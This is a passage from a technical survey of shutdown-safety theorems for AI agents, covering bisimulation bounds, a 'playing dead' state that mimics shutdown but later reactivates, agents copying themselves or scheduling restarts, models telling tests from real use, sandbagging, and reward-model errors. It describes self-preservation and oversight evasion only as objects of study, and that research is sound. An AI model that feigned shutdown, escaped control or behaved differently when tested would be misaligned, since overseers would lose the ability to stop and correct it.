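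If no states split, one can work out a sufficient δ by following the proof. Let r be the most probability that can shift towards unsafe states at any step, which is at most √δ/γ. If the agent used to stop within N steps on average, its new average time T satisfies T ≤ N + rNT, because at each of those N steps there is at most an extra chance r of having up to T steps still to go. To keep T within N + 1, r must be no more than 1/(N(N + 1)), which holds if

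δ ≤ γ²/(N(N + 1))².

With γ = 0.9, this is about 0.00005 for N = 11 and 0.000000008 for N = 100. The policy must also stay within ε of optimal when carried back to M, which lowers δ to about 0.00002 in the stop-or-continue example. Using the actual distance of 0.1 between "on" and "off", instead of √δ, raises δ to about 0.0002.

Both figures are very cautious. The simpler argument for reward errors allows errors of up to 0.0025 here, for the same policies within 0.05 of optimal. The switch that fails once in 100 attempts changes the environment by 0.0009, which is too much for either value of δ. But a direct calculation shows that every stationary policy within 0.05 of optimal in that environment still stops in under five steps on average.

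### Bounds with explicit constants

In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) measure the distance between environments. They weight the reward difference by 1 instead of 1 − γ, which makes distances 1/(1 − γ) times as large. They also let an action in one environment correspond to a different action in the other. By their measure, the environment with the faulty switch is about 0.009 from the original.

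Tao and colleagues show that if a policy is optimal in one environment, its shortfall in another is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the distance between them. So a policy that is optimal with the faulty switch would lose at most 20 × 0.009, or about 0.18, in the original environment. Never stopping loses 0.2 there, so the policy must stop, and it does so within about 100 steps on average. With the faulty switch, it takes about one step longer to stop.

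This guarantee covers a change that the calculated values of δ exclude, but it is very sensitive to imperfect training. The bound multiplies any shortfall in the first environment by (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 when γ = 0.9. If the agent is within 0.001 of optimal instead of exactly optimal, the total exceeds 0.2 and the guarantee no longer holds.

The bound is probably looser than it needs to be. Tao and colleagues tested it on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, running 100 trials for each of three discount factors. The loss always stayed below the bound, and also below a tighter bound of twice the distance, which they have not proved. If the tighter bound holds, the maximum loss for the faulty switch would be 0.018 instead of 0.18.

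They also give an upper bound on the distance that needs no fixed-point calculation. For each state and action, they add the change in reward to γR/(1 − γ) times the amount of probability that moves, where R is the largest possible reward. The bound is the largest of these sums divided by 1 − γ. For the faulty switch, though, it is 0.9, about a hundred times the true distance.

Developers who do not know the transition probabilities have to estimate them. Tao and colleagues derive how many samples of each action in each state are enough for the resulting policy to be within a chosen distance of optimal. With 10 states, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, their formula gives about 15 billion samples of each action in each state for a policy within 0.1 of optimal with 95% confidence.

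All these bounds concern discounted value, but the time to shutdown is an undiscounted total. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, define bisimulation distances without discounting. They define the distance between two states through a game. One player picks an action in one state to expose a difference in reward, and the other picks the best matching response in the other state. The distance is the total difference in reward when both play well. They prove that this distance limits how much the two states' optimal total rewards can differ, if those totals are finite.

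Zurek and colleagues' result applies to shutdown, although they do not discuss it. If the agent follows a fixed policy and receives 1 for every step it takes before shutdown, its total reward is its stopping time. Suppose an agent stops with probability 0.1 at each step, and a change lowers this to 0.099. The undiscounted distance between the two versions of "on" is 0.101, which is exactly the increase in the average stopping time, from 10 steps to 10.101.

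Without discounting, the distance can be infinite, and it can jump. A leak of one in a million barely affects a discounted total but is almost certain to matter eventually. In *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) point out that tiny changes in transition probabilities can cause such jumps in systems with labelled states and no actions. They propose a stricter kind of equivalence that prevents these jumps. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) gives an example in which two equivalent states move to a distance of 1 however small the change is, and proves that an efficient algorithm can identify the equivalent pairs at risk of such a jump.

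### The cost of computing the distance

Applying the theorem requires computing the distance between the two environments. Gunter and colleagues cite a worst-case running time that, for environments of equal size, grows slightly faster than the fifth power of the number of states. With 1,000 states and 10 actions in each environment, one round of the calculation could take on the order of 10¹⁷ operations. If every action has only one possible outcome, a round takes about 10⁷ operations because there is no probability to divide among outcomes.

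Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, reports timings for finding the distance between the starting square and the one next to it in a small game where an agent crosses a frozen lake.

| States | Standard fixed-point method | Policy iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 333 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 100 | 5,298 seconds | 392 seconds |
| 400 | exceeded two hours | ran out of memory |

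Policy iteration solves one large problem per round instead of many small ones, which saves time but needs more memory. Zurek and colleagues also found that, on ten random environments, a related method converges in far fewer rounds than the standard one. If the agent's policy is fixed, the problem is easier, and *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) gives a faster approximate algorithm for it. But an environment with 400 states is still tiny, especially since each state must include whatever the agent remembers.

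### Which agents count as safe

Gunter and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that an agent will ever be near-optimal for real-world goals, although near-optimality may be feasible in restricted settings such as chess. The theorem also requires the developers to know which reward the agent is optimising. If training has given the agent a different goal from the intended one, they cannot assume that it is near-optimal for the intended reward.

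Even when the theorem applies, (N, ε)-safety can mean very little. Gunter and colleagues show that the tiny change of giving every action an extra 1/N chance of leading to shutdown makes any environment safe by this definition. Every policy then stops within N steps on average. With N equal to a million, the agent could spend hundreds of thousands of steps resisting shutdown before it happened to be shut down. So the guarantee is only useful if N is small compared with the time the agent would need to do serious harm.

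One could exclude agents that resist at first and shut down later by defining the safe states more strictly. Gunter and colleagues suggest, for example, counting only states in which the agent shut down within five minutes of deployment. But this theorem cannot be used with such a deadline, because an agent that misses it can never reach a safe state. Any policy with even a small chance of missing the deadline therefore has an infinite average time to reach a safe state. Some near-optimal policies have such a chance, because they delay at each step with a very small probability, so the environment cannot be (N, ε)-safe for any N. With a deadline, the guarantee would have to be about the probability of shutdown instead of the average time.

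## A state that resembles shutdown but can be left

The theorem for near-optimal agents assumes that no unsafe state is very close to shutdown. Gunter and colleagues show why this assumption is necessary by adding a state in which the agent stays idle for a long time and then becomes active again. They call this "playing dead".

### Adding the copy

The original environment is safe and has one shutdown state, "off", which gives no reward. The new state is a near-copy of "off". In the copy, one action earns a tiny reward δ and, with probability δ, returns the agent to an active state where it can earn more. Every other action earns nothing and leaves the agent in the copy. (In the theorem, δ meant the limit on how far the environment may change.) An agent that always takes the rewarded action stays in the copy for 1/δ steps on average, or 1,000 steps if δ = 0.001.

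Let d be the bisimulation distance between the copy and "off", with weights of 1 − γ for rewards and γ for transitions. Only the waking action separates the two states.

1. It earns δ in the copy and 0 in "off", which contributes (1 − γ)δ.
2. From the copy, it leads back to the copy with probability 1 − δ and to the active state with probability δ. From "off", it always leads to "off". The transport cost is therefore (1 − δ)d plus δ times the distance from the active state to "off", which is at most 1 if all rewards lie between 0 and 1.
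3. So d ≤ (1 − γ)δ + γ[(1 − δ)d + δ] = δ + γ(1 − δ)d.
4. Rearranging gives d ≤ δ/(1 − γ + γδ).

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, this limit is 0.001/0.1009, or just under 0.01. For the stop-or-continue agent, the distance is only about 0.0019, because "on" is much closer to "off" than the limit assumes.

Gunter and colleagues then redirect every action that led to "off" so that it leads to the copy instead. This changes the other states by at most γ times the distance between the copy and "off", so the new environment is no further from the original than the copy is from "off". Choosing a small enough δ makes the two environments arbitrarily close.

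The isolation condition excludes all these environments. Every state in a nearby environment must resemble some state of the original. If an unsafe state resembles the original shutdown state, it also resembles the new shutdown state, and more closely than the condition allows. So for small enough changes, the condition allows only a safe state to correspond to the original shutdown state.

### What the example proves

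Theorem 5.10 of Gunter and colleagues states that the new environment is close to the original but that none of its near-optimal policies reach the safe states. In the environment as constructed, though, no policy can reach them, because every route now ends in the copy. Even an agent whose only goal was to shut down would fail. The example proves that a tiny change in the environment can make shutdown impossible, but it doesn't show what an agent would do if shutdown were still possible.

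The proof also includes the claim that near-optimal agents keep returning to active states forever, but this is false for some of them. An agent in the copy can stay there by never taking the waking action. If returning to activity is worth 1, staying lowers the policy's value by about 0.019, so the policy is still within 0.05 of optimal. This agent stays idle, even though it never shuts down by the formal definition.

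To see what an agent would choose, we can leave the real switch connected and give the stop-or-continue agent a third option. It can stop for real, which earns 1 and leads to "off", or play dead, which also earns 1 but leads to the copy. If returning to activity is worth 1, the value V of the copy satisfies

V = δ + γ[(1 − δ)V + δ], so V = δ(1 + γ)/(1 − γ + γδ) = 0.0019/0.1009 ≈ 0.019.

"Off" is worth 0, so shutting down is worth 1, while playing dead is worth about 1 + 0.9 × 0.019 = 1.017. The optimal agent therefore never reaches "off". It plays dead, wakes after about 1,000 steps, collects another 1 and plays dead again.

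In the original environment, the agent lost 0.2 by avoiding shutdown, because it had to give up the reward for stopping. The copy lets it avoid shutdown and still collect that reward, so the loss disappears even though the environment has changed by only about 0.002.

Some near-optimal agents still shut down in this version. An agent that always enters the real shutdown state loses only 0.017 compared with the optimal agent. But the optimal agent never shuts down, so the environment is not (N, ε)-safe for any N.

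The incentive to choose the copy over "off" weakens as the copy becomes more like "off". If δ is one in a million, the copy is worth only about 0.00002 more than "off". An imperfectly trained agent would be almost indifferent between them, and its choice could depend on accidents of training. With δ = 0.001, designers could make the optimal agent prefer real shutdown by giving it a reward of 0.002 for every step it spends in "off", which is worth 0.02 in total. This works only if whatever calculates the reward can distinguish "off" from the copy.

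The agent plays dead only because the copy of the shutdown state gives slightly more reward. Gunter and colleagues call this deceptive, but their model contains nobody to deceive. It would be deception in the ordinary sense if the agent chose the copy because an overseer would mistake it for shutdown.

### Why discounting hides the difference

Safety depends on whether the agent ever comes back, but the distance depends mainly on whether it comes back soon. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines two quantities that separate these questions. Let N be the number of steps an agent takes to reach a given state. Discounted reachability is the highest value of E[γᴺ] that any policy can achieve, and undiscounted reachability is the highest probability, under any policy, of ever reaching the state.

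With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, the discounted reachability of activity from the copy is 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009, while the undiscounted reachability is 1. About two-thirds of the 0.009 comes from the 1% chance that the agent wakes within ten steps. The agent has a 90% chance of sleeping for more than 100 steps, but waking that late adds almost nothing to the total.

A higher discount factor makes any given copy easier to distinguish from "off", but a longer-lasting copy can then take its place:

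| Discount factor γ | Upper limit on the distance from "off", for a copy that lasts 1,000 steps on average | Average duration at which this limit falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | about 1,000 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | about 10,000 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | about 100,000 steps |
| 0.9999 | 0.91 | about 1,000,000 steps |

Van Breugel, Sharma and Worrell explain in *Approximating a Behavioural Pseudometric without Discount for Probabilistic Systems* (2008) that all the discounted distances they consider give the same topology, which means that the same sequences of states get arbitrarily close to a given state under each of them. Removing the discount entirely gives a different topology, because differences then count equally however many steps away they are.

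One of the jumps in undiscounted distance that Fatmi and colleagues describe closely matches the case of a shutdown-like state that can be left. One state repeats for ever, while another has probability ε at each step of moving to a state with a different label. The distance between the two is 0 when ε is 0, but 1 for any ε above 0. They warn that treating such states as one may be unsafe when the probabilities are uncertain.

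Such pairs can be common. In one of Fatmi and colleagues' benchmark models, which has 5,192 states, merging all equivalent states leaves 16. Merging only the states that are sure to remain similar after any small enough change leaves 2,765.

The share of time that the agent spends active can also jump. In the example above, it is active for about one step in every 1,000, and this share shrinks with δ. But if each active period also lasted 1/δ steps on average, the agent would be active half the time however small δ was, though it would never wake if δ were 0. *Occupation measures arising in finite stochastic games* (2020) states that, as a change to a system shrinks to zero, long-run averages may not converge to their original values if the change alters which groups of states the system keeps returning to.

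A developer who wants an agent to stay off presumably cares about the thousandth step as much as the first. Zurek and colleagues note that researchers often discount future rewards for mathematical convenience, which can shift the objective towards short-term rewards. A discount factor that suits training may therefore be a poor choice for judging whether two states are equally safe.

### What isolation requires of a real shutdown procedure

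Developers first have to decide what counts as shutdown. Besides a deadline, Gunter and colleagues suggest requiring that the agent has created no remote subagents, though they acknowledge this may be hard to measure.

A paused program is the most obvious example of a state that resembles shutdown. It does nothing and earns no reward until something resumes it. If developers count the pause as safe, they must ensure that the agent cannot leave it. If they don't count it as safe, it may still be close enough to "off" to violate isolation.

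A time limit that turns a pause into full shutdown would help. Suppose that at each step the paused agent has a 0.1 chance of moving to "off" and a 0.001 chance of waking. Its chance of waking before it shuts down is then only about 1%. This fits a result in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, which proves that two equivalent states remain close under every small enough change exactly when their random moves can be paired so that both are certain to reach the same state. A pause that always leads to "off" meets this condition, but a permanent pause does not, because the paused agent never reaches "off".

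Harmless states can also violate isolation. An agent that is saving its files before it powers down may earn no reward and be unable to do anything except continue to "off". This state is at distance zero from "off", so isolation fails unless developers count it as safe too.

Suppose an agent has copied itself to another server or scheduled a program to restart it next month. If the model's states record only whether the original process is running, the model classes the agent as "off", and no distance can reveal the problem. If the states also record the copy or the scheduled program, developers can treat "off with a restart scheduled" as a separate, unsafe state.

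The later the restart would happen, the closer this state is to real shutdown, because later rewards count for less. A delegated process that immediately continued to earn a large reward would make the two states very different, while a dormant one would make them look almost the same.

People may also restart the system themselves. Gunter and colleagues treat shutdown as the end of a run, after which people can decide what to do and begin a new one, so an ordinary restart does not count as leaving a safe state. But an agent might influence that decision before it shuts down, for example by leaving behind a fault that only it can repair, and a model that ends at shutdown would not include this.

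Watching an apparently inactive agent is a slow way to check whether it can become active again. If it wakes with probability 0.001 per step, an observer has about a 10% chance of seeing it wake within 100 steps and needs about 3,000 steps for a 95% chance. Even 3,000 steps without waking would be weak evidence against a much smaller chance of waking.

Gunter and colleagues compare playing dead to an episode that Joel Lehman and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made self-replicating programs replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population eventually rose anyway, because some programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop replicating when they received them.

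Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment. The programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, which gave them a chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

The episode shows that inactivity during a test can mislead, but it is not evidence about AI agents. The programs were not choosing actions to maximise a discounted reward, and Ofria was not trying to shut them down. The programs also stopped in response to particular inputs, whereas the agent in the copy wakes at random.

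## A fixed language-model policy that meets slightly different inputs

The theorem for near-optimal agents requires a known reward and an agent that comes close to maximising it, which few language models do. The second theorem of Gunter and colleagues (Theorem 6.5) needs no reward. It takes one particular model, whose parameters stay fixed, and limits how much less likely the model is to shut down when its inputs and surroundings differ slightly from those in testing. (Further training would change the policy itself, which calls for a different measure of distance.)

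Safety here means the probability S that the agent ever reaches the safe states from a given mix of starting situations. Requiring certainty would rule out most language models, because a model that samples its words gives at least a tiny probability to any text. Developers can estimate S by running the model many times in a sandbox. If 3,000 independent runs all end in shutdown, they can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

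### Turning a language model into a policy

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Gunter and colleagues fit it into an MDP as follows:

- A state combines the model's internal representation of the text so far with facts that the model cannot see, such as whether a copy of it is running elsewhere. The representation is the list of numbers, called activations, that one of the model's layers computes from the text.
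- An action is a token.
- The policy is the model itself. In each state, it takes each action with the probability that the model gives to that token. The hidden facts have no influence on this choice.
- The transition function supplies the next input. Usually this is the same text with the new token added, but when the model finishes a message, a user or a program may reply.

Suppose a user in testing writes "shut down when the report is finished", and a user in real use writes "once the report is done, switch yourself off". The two requests have slightly different representations. So do all the later states, because their text still contains the request. The policy is the same function in both cases, evaluated at slightly different points.

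### The distance between two settings

The distance between the tested setting and the new one is

½ n b D + E,

where n is the number of states and the other quantities are:

- D, the movement of the representations. It adds up how far each state's representation moves.
- b, the steepness of the policy. It limits how much the token probabilities can change, in total, for each unit that a representation moves. With b = 4, a movement of 0.01 changes them by at most 0.04, counting increases and decreases alike.
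- E, the change in the environment. It adds up the changes in all the transition probabilities, for every state, token and next state.

Developers have to match the states of the two settings beforehand, a step that the bisimulation distance does not require. A real input with no counterpart in testing counts as a change in the mix of starting situations. If 5% of real runs begin in situations that nobody tested, those runs can lower S by at most 0.05.

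The two distances also differ greatly in how much they change when an agent plays dead. Redirecting a transition that led to "off" with probability 1 to a near-copy of "off" barely changes the bisimulation distance, because the two states are so alike. The same change adds 2 to E in Theorem 6.5, because the probability of moving to "off" falls from 1 to 0 and the probability of moving to the copy rises from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore needs no isolation condition, but it still assumes that the agent cannot leave the safe states in the new setting.

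The formula includes ½ because token probabilities always add up to 1. If they change by 0.04 in total, the increases come to 0.02 and the decreases to 0.02, so the probability of moving to any particular next state changes by at most 0.02. Gunter and colleagues add up this limit over all n possible next states, which gives the factor n. With 1,000 states, the sum is 20. But the total change in the next-state probabilities cannot exceed the total change in the token probabilities, 0.04. Limiting this total directly for each current state would replace ½n with 1.

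### How much safety can fall

A state is undecided if the agent has not shut down but still has some chance of doing so. Let Q be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities between undecided states, and let λ be its largest eigenvalue. The closer λ is to 1, the longer the agent stays undecided, as with ρ for near-optimal agents.

For small enough changes, Theorem 6.5 limits the loss of safety to the distance multiplied by

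(1 − λ)⁻¹ (1 + (1 − λ)⁻¹) × (number of safe states).

The derivation works with the change in transition probabilities that results from the policy and the environment together:

1. Let r list the probability of entering a safe state in one step from each undecided state. The agent may do so after 0, 1, 2 or more steps among the undecided states, so its chances of ever shutting down are (I + Q + Q² + …)r = (I − Q)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. Averaging these over the starting situations gives S. (Starting in a safe state adds only a constant.)
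2. A small change in r changes these chances by (I − Q)⁻¹δr. A small change in Q changes them by about (I − Q)⁻¹δQ(I − Q)⁻¹r. The first expression contains (I − Q)⁻¹ once and the second contains it twice.
3. Gunter and colleagues replace each (I − Q)⁻¹ by its largest eigenvalue, 1/(1 − λ). This gives (1 − λ)⁻¹ + (1 − λ)⁻², which is the factor above.
4. The changes in the transition probabilities add up to no more than the distance. Multiplying by the distance and the number of safe states gives the bound.

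The replacement in step 3 is not valid in general, because a matrix can magnify some vectors by more than its largest eigenvalue. For example, an agent that passes through 100 states in a fixed order takes 100 steps to finish, but its λ is 0. The bound is still correct because the agent visits any one undecided state at most 1/(1 − λ) times on average, so a change in that state's transitions can cause harm only that many times. This argument also gives a much smaller factor, 1/(2(1 − λ)), regardless of the number of safe states.

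The smaller factor is the best possible. Suppose an agent has a single undecided state, where it stays with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise shuts down. A trap is a state from which the agent can never shut down. It might, for instance, have copied itself to a server that nobody else can reach. If a probability of x moves from shutdown to a trap, S falls from 1 to (0.1 − x)/0.1, a loss of 10x. The transition probabilities change by 2x in total, since one falls by x and another rises by x, so the loss is 5 times the change, whereas the theorem's bound is 110 times the change.

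| λ | Average steps in the undecided state | Loss per unit of change in the one-state example | Factor in Theorem 6.5, for one safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 110 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 10,100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,001,000 |

With λ = 0.9 and x = 0.01, the agent loses 0.1 of its safety. The theorem's upper bound on that loss is 110 × 0.02 = 2.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The theorem guarantees a loss below 0.01 only if the total change is under 0.00009 at λ = 0.9 and under 0.000001 at λ = 0.99.

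### Jumps in safety

As with the stop-or-continue agent, an arbitrarily small change can make safety jump up. For example, the change could give an agent in a trap a tiny chance of being shut down at each step. S is therefore not upper semicontinuous.

Safety cannot jump down in the same way, because the agent visits each undecided state only a limited number of times on average. If it passes through a state ten times and each visit now carries a 1 in a million chance of falling into a trap, the added risk is at most 1 in 100,000. So S is lower semicontinuous.

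The safe states are an exception. If the new setting gave "off" even a tiny chance of leading back to activity, as in the playing-dead example, S could fall from 1 to 0 at once. The theorem assumes this doesn't happen.

### Why the theorem covers only small changes

The proof leaves out products of two small changes and applies only if the change is too small to cut off any route to shutdown. Like the theorem for near-optimal agents, it does not establish how small the change must be.

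The rate of loss measured at the starting point can be a misleading guide to the effect of larger changes. Suppose that at each step an agent stays undecided with probability 0.9, shuts down with probability 0.09 and falls into a trap with probability 0.01, so that S is 0.9. If the agent then becomes more hesitant, with probability moving from shutting down to staying undecided 0.01 at a time, the first change lowers S by about 0.01, but the last removes the agent's remaining chance of shutting down and lowers S from 0.5 to 0.

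A simpler argument covers changes of any size. Imagine running the agent in both settings side by side, with the two runs making the same move whenever the probabilities allow it. If no representation moves by more than d, and the environment's response to any token shifts by a probability of at most e, the runs separate at each step with probability at most ½bd + e. A run that shuts down in the old setting can fail to do so in the new one only if the two have separated first. So

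loss of safety ≤ N(½bd + e),

where N is the average number of steps that the agent spends undecided in the old setting. For the hesitating agent, N is 10 and the total probability moved is 0.09, which gives a limit of 0.9. That is exactly the loss when all of it has moved.

### Too many states

Texts only grow as a model writes. If each state contains the whole text so far, the agent can never return to an earlier undecided state, so λ is 0 and the theorem's factor is just 2 for each safe state. (States can recur if the agent discards old text.)

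But the number of states is then enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, and n and D both include every one. Even 1,000 states are too many for the theorem to give a useful limit. If each state moves by 0.001 and b is 1, then D is 1 and the distance is 500, so the theorem limits the loss of a probability to 1,000, although a probability can't fall by more than 1. The side-by-side argument limits the loss to 0.5, because the agent takes at most 1,000 steps and the runs separate with probability at most 0.0005 at each step.

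Gunter and colleagues write that nobody needs to consider every state explicitly, since developers can measure safety by running the model. That is true of S but not of the distance as they define it. The side-by-side version is closer to what they want. Developers can refine it to use only the states the agent visits in test runs, weighted by how often it visits them, and can estimate those states and weights from a sample.

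### How steep language models are

The theorem assumes that the policy is differentiable and that its steepness has a finite limit. Gunter and colleagues say the maximum steepness can be computed efficiently from the network. However, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, explain that finding the exact value is computationally hard, so researchers use upper limits instead.

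These limits can be enormous. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with a provable limit on how much a change in the input could change the output. A model with 145 million parameters and a limit below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to raise the limit to 10²⁶⁴. They measured changes differently from Gunter and colleagues, but no choice of units would make such a limit useful. They also found that the model's activations stayed far below the worst case the limit allows.

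Measurements on particular inputs give much smaller numbers. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B processes the prompt "The capital of France is". In the most sensitive of 4,096 directions, a small shift in the input representation grew by a factor of 615 by the last layer's output. The factor was 31 in the 50th most sensitive direction and almost zero in the least sensitive.

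The figure of 615 is not b, because the model still has to convert this output into token probabilities. The final step of that conversion is called softmax. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that softmax's output moves at most half as far as its input, so any great steepness must come from the earlier layers.

If b were about 600 and an agent wrote 1,000 tokens before shutting down, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 would require every representation to move by less than about 0.00000003. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) found that, in a different model, rounding in 16-bit arithmetic alone produced disturbances of about 0.0005.

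Longer texts make the problem worse. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text, and Jaca and colleagues found that its sensitivity grows roughly with the square root of the text's length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) describes the same growth in mathematical estimates of this sensitivity, and notes that it has no limit unless the size of the input values is limited. An agent's record of its work may be 100 times as long as a test prompt, which would make attention about ten times as sensitive.

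Jaca and colleagues also found that small disturbances spread. They shifted the representation of a prompt by 0.00025 to 0.0005 and compared the texts that a 1.5-billion-parameter model then wrote. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs chose identical tokens at first, while the difference persisted inside the model. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged.

These runs separate much as the side-by-side argument describes, but the model always chose the most probable token. Under that rule, the chance of choosing a token jumps from 0 to 1 when it becomes the most probable, so the policy has no finite steepness and Theorem 6.5 does not apply. These jumps can be highly irregular. Islam and colleagues shifted an input until two tokens were almost equally probable, then tested a grid of points 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The chosen token differed between about 16% of neighbouring points. If the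 model sampled its tokens instead, each of the two would keep almost the same probability across the grid.

Two texts that separate may also both end in shutdown. The side-by-side bound counts every separation as a complete failure, even when the model only chose a different word for "finished". If only one separation in 100 affected whether the agent shuts down, the loss would be 100 times smaller.

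Some evidence suggests that typical changes do little harm. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) reports that small random shifts to the representations of 100 mathematics, programming and science prompts usually had little effect on the expected value of the model's continuation. But the differences between a test and real use are systematic, not random.

### When the model can tell a test from real use

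Gunter and colleagues expected the bound to become harder to use as models improve. Developers can make test inputs similar to real ones, but a more capable model will detect subtler differences. Its representations of test and real inputs will then be further apart, which increases D. This is a particular problem for the safety schemes Gunter and colleagues had in mind, which rely on a model being unable to detect when anyone is monitoring it.

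Several studies have found such a separation inside models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) separated test prompts from real ones in Llama-3.3-70B using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the separation grew with model size.

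The trend with size is uncertain, however, because Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, which did not follow it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, cautions that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of test recognition they measure.

More recently, in *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination.

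| Developer | AUROC, from the oldest model tested to the newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

The newest model did best in each of these families, as Gunter and colleagues would expect. Li and colleagues warn that their real transcripts came from public sources and may not match any provider's traffic. The ratings also depended on which model wrote the transcript.

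Models may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates a model's activations into text. The translations showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

None of these results gives the distance that Theorem 6.5 requires. A probe can separate two groups of representations perfectly even if the distance between them is tiny, as long as it is consistent. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises the possibility that probes detect the standard layout of test questions and not the fact of being tested. That would matter a great deal for claims about what models know, but not for the theorem, because a large distance weakens the bound whatever its cause. Developers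 with access to a model's activations can measure the distance directly, as Gunter and colleagues point out.

A large movement need not change behaviour, either. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. The theorem would give no useful guarantee for such a model, because it multiplies the movement by the steepness in the worst direction.

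Whether the agent keeps accepting shutdown depends on how sharply its behaviour changes along the direction that separates tests from real use. Some experiments suggest that moving in this direction can change behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues found that adjusting related internal features could partly reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Li and colleagues cite other studies in which similar adjustments changed safety-relevant behaviour.

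Random disturbances are a poor way to look for this kind of steepness, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random shift typically moves only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. It is more informative to pair each test input with a real input that contains the same request, and compare the model's next-token probabilities on the two. These measured differences can replace ½bd in the side-by-side bound, which then doesn't require knowing the steepness. The check can still miss a model that resists shutdown only in response to some rare cue, if none of the paired inputs contains that cue.

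## Fine-tuning with a learned reward and a limit on drift

Developers rarely write a language model's reward by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then take a model they already trust and train it to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Training tries to maximise

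E[R(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

Here x is a complete run of the agent, R(x) is the reward model's score, π₀ is the trusted model and π is the new one. The penalty is β times the KL divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)),

which has the nat as its unit. If every run of the new model is twice as likely as it was under the trusted model, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

Suppose that the trusted model resists shutdown in one run in a million. Developers can check that the reward model is nearly right and that the new model has not moved far from the trusted one, but both checks use averages. The reward error is averaged over the answers that people judged, and the KL divergence is averaged over the new model's runs. Resistance to shutdown starts out so rare that it barely affects either average.

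### Low average error in the reward

A limit on the error in every reward protects an agent with a wide enough margin, but a small average error doesn't limit the error on actions that are rare in the data. For example, suppose the stop-or-continue agent has γ = 0.9 and its reward model was trained on data from a trusted agent that continues only 0.1% of the time. The model's only error is to give continuing a reward of 0.11 per step instead of 0.08, so its average error is 0.03 × 0.001 = 0.00003. But continuing for ever then seems to be worth 1.1, which is more than stopping, so an agent that optimises this reward never stops.

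Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. It has two halves, and the example can illustrate both:

- If the data cover every state and action, a low enough average error guarantees that optimising the learned reward loses little true reward. Let w be the smallest share of the data that any state and action has. An average error of a then means that no single error exceeds a/w. The stop-or-continue agent tolerates errors below 0.01, so it is safe if a is below 0.01w, which is 0.00001 when w is 0.1%.
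- No fixed average error is low enough for all data. Whatever the figure, there are data distributions under which a reward model achieves it and still leads the agent badly astray. In the example, one only has to make continuing rarer.

Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

Krakovna and Kramar study an extreme case, in which training leaves some rewards entirely open. The rewards of states that the agent never visited in training can be swapped without changing the fit to the training data, so their swapping argument applies to trained agents. Training also left the goal open for an agent in the video game CoinRun, because the coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end. The shutdown result assumes that the agent cannot return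 from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Tarsney cautions that theorems with such substantial assumptions give only limited support to general claims about power-seeking. The weakest assumption is probably that the agent's goal is a random draw from those that fit its training, since a network extrapolates from its training data in some systematic way. However, developers can't tell which way from a low error on familiar states.

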